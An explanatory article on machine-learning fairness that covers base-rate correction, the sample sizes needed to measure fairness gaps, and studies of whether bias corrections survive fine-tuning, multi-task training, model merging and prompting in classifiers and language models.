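If only base rates have changed, a developer can estimate the new rates without outcome data from the new population. In the earlier example, the affected group's approval rate of 36% must equal $0.6p + 0.3(1-p)$, so the base rate $p$ is 0.2. Scores that were calibrated for a base rate of 0.5 are now too high for this group. The developer can correct them with Bayes' rule by dividing their odds by four, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.5.

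Asiaee and Aryan use estimates of this kind to correct the scores and then choose thresholds that restore demographic parity. In simulated data, about 500 people per group were enough to bring the gap in approval rates below 5 points. The full method cut the gap from 10.6 points to 2.0, but choosing new thresholds on the old scores cut it to 2.3. A developer who only wants equal approval rates can therefore skip the estimation.

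Restoring demographic parity lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates rose from 3 points to 15. On the Adult data, resampled to create new base rates, accuracy fell by 0.5 points when the groups' base rates were 20% and 25%, and by 2.5 points when they were 15% and 40%.

These estimates depend on the assumption behind them, and data without outcomes can't always show when that assumption is wrong. An approval rate of 36% would also result if the base rate had stayed at 0.5 and the true positive rate had fallen from 0.6 to 0.42. The developer would then wrongly conclude that equalized odds still held, despite an 18-point gap in true positive rates.

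Checking equalized odds therefore requires many local outcomes. To measure a gap in approval rates to within 5 points with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly 740 people from each group. Measuring a gap in true positive rates to the same precision requires about 740 actual positives from each group, or 3,700 people with known outcomes per group if the base rate is 20%.

Fairness measurements from smaller samples can be badly misleading. Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets and measured the fairness of the same model each time, and the results varied widely.

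Schrouff and colleagues designed tests that use a small local dataset to find out what has changed. The developer first draws a diagram of which variables influence which. For each variable, the developer reweights the data so that the variables influencing it match between the two populations, then tests whether the variable itself still differs. A significant result shows where the populations differ, but the tests may miss a real difference when the sample is small, so passing them doesn't prove that the correction will hold.

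A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can compare approval rates in the new region almost immediately, but to compare true positive rates, it has to obtain repayment records from other lenders, or approve some low-scoring applicants at random and wait to see who repays.

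## Does rebalancing for one task carry over to another?

A bank that has equalised its error rates for loan repayment may want to predict something else about the same applicants, such as who will still have an account in five years. It can't reuse the thresholds, because it calculated them from the error rates for repayers and defaulters, and applicants would be divided differently under the new outcome.

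Suppose the corrected model approves 60% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both age groups, and half of each group repay. Among older people, 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters keep their accounts. Among younger people, half of repayers and half of defaulters do. Suppose also that, among people with the same age group and repayment outcome, approval is unrelated to keeping an account. The model then approves 55% of the older people who stay and 45% of the younger ones, and 33% of the older people who leave and 45% of the younger ones. The model has no gap between age groups for repayment, but it has gaps of about 10 points among people who stay and 12 points among people who leave. There would be no gap if repayers kept their accounts at the same rate in both age groups, and defaulters did too.

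Demographic parity is an exception because it ignores the outcome. If scores have the same distribution in every group, any threshold gives equal approval rates, whatever the bank uses the score for. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to correct a model that makes several predictions at once. Earlier methods handled only one output, and correcting each output separately isn't enough. Suppose a model offers a loan to half of each age group and a credit card to half of each. If both offers go to the same older people but to different younger people, then half of the older group and none of the younger group receive both. Matching the outputs' joint distribution across groups avoids this, though the usual objections to demographic parity still apply.

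For criteria that depend on the outcome, the only thing a developer can reuse is the network underneath the score.

### Fine-tuning from a corrected model

A developer can train a network on one task with a bias correction, then replace its last layer and fine-tune the network (train it further) on a second task. If the correction changed the learned features, the second model may start out fairer.

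Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether correcting a model for one task carries over to another in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They corrected the language model RoBERTa on one dataset, then fine-tuned all of its layers on another without correction. Their six datasets cover four tasks: detecting hate speech, detecting toxic posts, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, and coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to). Hate speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag posts in African American English more often than other posts. The occupation and coreference models do better when a person's gender fits the stereotype for the job.

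Jin and colleagues used two corrections. One penalises the model for relying on particular words, such as the names of groups. The other trains the model so that a second classifier can't recover the protected attribute from its features. Neither reweights subgroups, so these experiments test upstream correction in general, not rebalancing itself.

In the table, the disparity score for hate speech sums the absolute gaps between the false positive rate for each group's name and the overall rate on 77,000 test sentences, so lower is better. The toxicity column gives the share of African American English posts that the model correctly let through, assuming all were harmless. The coreference column gives the difference in F1 score, a measure of accuracy, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

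| Training | Hate speech on Gab: disparity | Hate speech on Stormfront: disparity | Toxicity: posts let through | Coreference: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second task only, no correction | 20.0 | 11.5 | 78.8% | 8.0 |
| Both tasks, no correction | 14.0 | 8.3 | 79.0% | 10.5 |
| Both tasks, first one corrected | 12.2 | 6.9 | 81.2% | 9.3 |
| Second task only, corrected directly | 4.2 | 3.8 | 77.5% | not reported |

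The corrected models had smaller disparities than ordinarily fine-tuned ones on the first three tasks, with about the same accuracy or better. But most of the improvement on hate speech came simply from training on a second hate speech dataset. On Gab, a social network, that alone cut the disparity by 6 points, and the correction cut it by another 1.8, which is less than the variation between runs. On coreference, training first on biographies widened the gap, and the correction reversed only about half of the increase.

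The effect was much clearer when both rounds used the same kind of data. Jin and colleagues split the Gab dataset in half, corrected a model on one half and fine-tuned it on the other. The disparity score was 10.0 with the correction, 17.7 without it, and 4.8 when they corrected the second model directly.

Correcting one model for several biases was less reliable than correcting it for one. A model corrected on Gab posts and toxic tweets passed on some of both corrections. When Jin and colleagues swapped Gab for Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, one version of the model had a disparity score of 21.3 on Gab, slightly worse than with no correction. When they corrected for three biases, five of the six runs with one choice of corrections produced a useless coreference model.

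### When the new data decides

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained it to predict 28 occupations from over 400,000 online biographies and toxicity from nearly 130,000 Wikipedia comments. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the pretrained model's word representations, removed the directions associated with gender, or replaced all its weights with random ones.

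None of these changes had much effect on the occupation classifier. Removing gender directions reduced the pretrained model's association between pronouns and jobs, but the final classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies used "he" as when they used "she". Even a model with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations (correlation 0.93). In the toxicity task, noise or random weights modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink.

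Steed and colleagues used a regression to see what predicted the gaps in the final models. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the correction had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. For toxicity, a 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning a group was associated with a 6.3% rise in the false positive rate, and a large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with a 3.7% rise.

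Rebalancing the biographies so that each occupation had as many women as men barely helped, and the gaps before and after had a correlation of 0.94. Steed and colleagues suggest that balancing the pronouns leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so a biography can still contain phrases that the model associates with women. In the toxicity data, deleting every comment that mentioned a group reduced the bias only in a model without pretraining. RoBERTa had already learned from the web how people use a word like "gay", and it still classified the word on its own as toxic after fine-tuning on the remaining comments.

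The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues corrected a classifier on one task, then fine-tuned it on a similar one. Steed and colleagues corrected general associations in a pretrained model before it had seen any labelled examples, and measured those associations with fill-in-the-blank sentences. They consider their findings broadly consistent with Jin's, since in both cases fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

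### What fine-tuning overwrites

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a simple example of why some biases survive. Take a linear classifier with weights $w$, trained on one task and then fine-tuned on cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from another. Each step of training adds a multiple of one of these cases to the weights, so the final weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \sum_i c_i x_i$$

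for some numbers $c_i$. If a feature is zero in all the new cases, its weight can't change. Suppose a lender's first model learned to mark down rural applicants, and the new data contain only city applicants. The rural weight stays exactly where it was, and it affects the first rural applicant who turns up.

The same arithmetic applies to a correction. If the developer had set the rural weight to zero in the first model, it would stay at zero through fine-tuning on city applicants. But if the new data include rural applicants and living in a rural area predicts the new outcome, training will move the weight away from zero again. This would explain why Steed and colleagues' changes had so little effect, because the model learned the same associations again from the biographies. Jin and colleagues' results for hate speech models are consistent with this. After a correction, the names of groups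 had little influence on the predictions, and the gradient, which determines how fast training changes that influence, was also small. Both stayed small throughout the second round of training.

Salman and colleagues used images to test whether bias carries over. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard dataset for pretraining, and then adapted a network pretrained on the altered dataset to other datasets with no squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused mistakes, consistently when they retrained only the last layer and less so when they retrained every layer. The bias carried over even if few of the original pictures had squares.

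They then put squares on images of every class in the new data, so that a square no longer predicted anything. Retraining every layer on this data removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it fully. A developer with balanced data for the new task therefore has a reason to retrain the whole network. (The last-layer retraining in the earlier section kept the task the same and changed only the balance of the data.)

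In one experiment that tested rebalancing directly, they trained two networks to tell old faces from young ones, using 10,000 CelebA images each. The first set had 2,500 images of each combination of age and sex. The second had 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then fine-tuned both networks on the same new faces. The network that started from unbalanced data was always more sensitive to sex, even when the new data contained equal numbers of all four combinations and they retrained every layer. So balancing the data for the first task helped with the second. But both tasks were to classify faces by age, which is about as favourable a case as possible.

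In other work on images, the fine-tuning data also mattered a great deal. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that fine-tuned models inherit biases from pretraining, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with a negligible effect on performance. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit and Ray, 2023) found that networks pretrained on labelled images kept more of their biases than networks pretrained without labels, and that large fine-tuning datasets were more likely to introduce new biases.

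Freezing the layers prevents fine-tuning from overwriting a correction, but when Jin and colleagues tried it, it worked in only one case out of three. With a frozen network, the disparity on Gab fell from 12.2 to 7.8, but the F1 score fell from 49.9 to 45.4. On Stormfront the disparity rose from 6.9 to 8.2. On toxic tweets, the share of African American English posts that the model let through fell from 81% to 65%, and overall accuracy fell from 91% to 83%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a new last layer on frozen features has less to draw on and relies on simple but misleading patterns.

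### Borrowing group labels from another task

Fine-tuning on one task and then another loses much of the correction. Aguirre and Dredze (2024), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, trained on both tasks at the same time. This also helps a developer who has group labels for only one of the tasks. The two tasks share a network, each with its own last layer, and a fairness penalty applies only to the task with group labels. The penalty changes the shared layers, so it can affect the other task too.

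Their measure of unfairness, $\varepsilon$, is based on equalized odds. It is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of getting the same prediction, among people with the same true label. A value of 0 means the groups' chances are equal, and 0.8 means that one group's chance can be 2.2 times another's.

| Task without group labels | No fairness penalty | Penalty using the task's own labels | Penalty using the other task's labels |
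|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Diagnoses in hospital notes | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech | 1.58 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Topic of product reviews | 1.42 | 1.04 | 0.86 |

Borrowed labels did at least as well as the task's own labels every time, and the F1 score was never more than 0.9 points below the ordinary model's. When Aguirre and Dredze trained on both tasks simultaneously, $\varepsilon$ was 0.80, compared with 1.42 when they trained on the labelled task first and on hate speech afterwards. This fits the linear example, since simultaneous training keeps the penalty active while the second task's data change the weights.

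The same approach can combine two protected attributes. Aguirre and Dredze gave the network one attribute (age or sex) for each of the two review tasks, and measured fairness across all four combinations of age and sex. $\varepsilon$ was 0.58 for sentiment and 0.82 for topic, both lower than for a single-task model given both attributes.

Some of these gains are doubtful. For deaths in hospital, training on two tasks with no fairness penalty gave 0.17, better than with any penalty. The hate speech test set has 681 posts, of which about 35 target Hispanic people. If a fifth of those are harmless, as in the whole test set, the false positive rate for that group depends on about seven posts. The labels borrowed for this task also described the dialect of the person tweeting rather than the group that a post attacks. The penalty may have worked mainly by reducing overfitting.

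The biggest limitation is that Aguirre and Dredze still used group labels for the second task, to choose the best model from a search over many settings. When they chose by fairness on the labelled task instead, two of the four models they tested were less fair than a model trained with no penalty. A developer can do without group labels in the training data but still needs some to check the result.

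The partner task doesn't have to be similar. For tweet sentiment, borrowing labels from product reviews ($\varepsilon$ = 0.23) worked better than borrowing from hate speech posts (0.28). Borrowing from the diagnosis task gave 0.32, almost no improvement on 0.33. Aguirre and Dredze suspect the network never learned that task well alongside tweets.

### Merging fine-tuned models

Developers can also combine models without further training. Subtracting a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version gives what researchers call a task vector. Adding this vector to the pretrained model gives it the new skill, and adding several vectors can give it several skills. With pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tuned weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, the merged model is

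$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\theta_k - \theta_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change.

In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) used task arithmetic to combine subgroups instead of tasks. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2 7B separately on hate speech data about each gender or racial group, then merged the results. On the gender data, accuracy was highest at a $\lambda$ of about 0.2, but the gaps between groups were large. From about 0.3 upwards, the gaps narrowed and accuracy stayed competitive with ordinary fine-tuning. Merging improved fairness over ordinary fine-tuning for five of seven gender subgroups but only three of eight racial ones.

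They also took a model fine-tuned on everyone and added the vector for a single badly served subgroup. Adding the vector for men steadily narrowed the average gaps and slightly raised accuracy. Adding the vector for Native Americans widened the gaps. Adding the vector for women raised accuracy for trans women but worsened the fairness measures for men. Some subgroups are tiny, with 153 Native American examples and 114 non-binary ones in the whole dataset.

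Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues prove an upper bound on the demographic parity gap. The bound grows as the subgroups' coefficients move away from 1 and is larger for subgroups with longer vectors. The proof assumes that the evenly merged model has no gap and that the coefficients average 1. Their experiments used the same $\lambda$ for every subgroup, between 0 and 1, so the coefficients average 1 only when $\lambda = 1$. The bound therefore explains little about the curves they measured.

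All the merged models were trained on the same task, so the study doesn't show whether a bank could merge a corrected repayment model with a fraud model and keep the correction. The correction might be lost, because models that each satisfy a fairness criterion can violate it when combined, as with the loan and credit card offers above.

### Prompts and large language models

Many developers now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, without changing its weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that earlier studies found little connection between a model's bias before and after adaptation partly because they measured the two differently. They measured both by how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun than when it contains a female one. They tested Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon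 40B and Mistral 7B on 3,160 sentences. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in every model. In a question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. None of the prompts they tried reduced bias consistently.

A high correlation means that the same occupations stay the most biased, but the bias can still shrink. In the larger Llama model, a plain instruction cut average bias from 22% to 10%, although the pattern across occupations hardly changed. Steed and colleagues' correlations also don't measure whether bias shrank. Since prompting leaves the weights alone, bias surviving a prompt is less surprising than bias surviving fine-tuning.

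Further training changes these biases little unless the developer targets them. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in more than 780 snapshots of language models taken during training. A model's bias score was the share of sentence pairs in which it preferred the stereotyped version, so 50% is neutral. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little during the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Preferences tended to be most stereotyped for sentences whose wording matched common word pairings in the pretraining text.

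Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining, but their comparison of 25 mixtures of pretraining data suggests that this won't be easy. Leaving out Reddit text moved the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Filtering for quality raised the overall score on one benchmark by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. These scores measure stereotyping rather than error rates, and Steed and colleagues found that such scores did little to predict the final classifier's behavior once they accounted for the fine-tuning data.

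Tests of deliberate corrections give mixed results. *GRADIEND* (2025) presents a method for editing a trained model's weights to reduce bias, and compares using it before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a pronoun task alone reduced bias in most of the models, so the edit added little. In GPT-2, the edit reduced bias, but the effect disappeared if the model was fine-tuned afterwards. Editing after fine-tuning avoids this problem and left accuracy unaffected in seven of ten cases, but the developer has to repeat the edit for every new task. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that corrections by fine-tuning often work well on the dataset or type of bias they target but generalise poorly to others.

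These models have at most 70 billion parameters and are well behind the leading commercial ones of 2026, which may respond differently.

### Choosing what to correct first

Whether a correction is worth carrying over to another task also depends on what it removed. The name of a religious group is a misleading clue in both of Jin and colleagues' hate speech datasets, so a model that has learned to ignore it is better prepared for either. In coreference, the model often needs gendered pronouns, so Jin and colleagues couldn't apply one of their simplest baselines, which blanks out the words linked to a bias. A hospital would have the same problem if it trained a network to hide patients' sex when predicting the length of their stay, then reused it to predict breast cancer, which is far more common in women.

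A developer who expects to reuse a network should therefore correct it only for clues that will also be misleading in later tasks, and correct for the rest separately in each task. The developer can still use group thresholds at that stage, recalculated for the new outcome.
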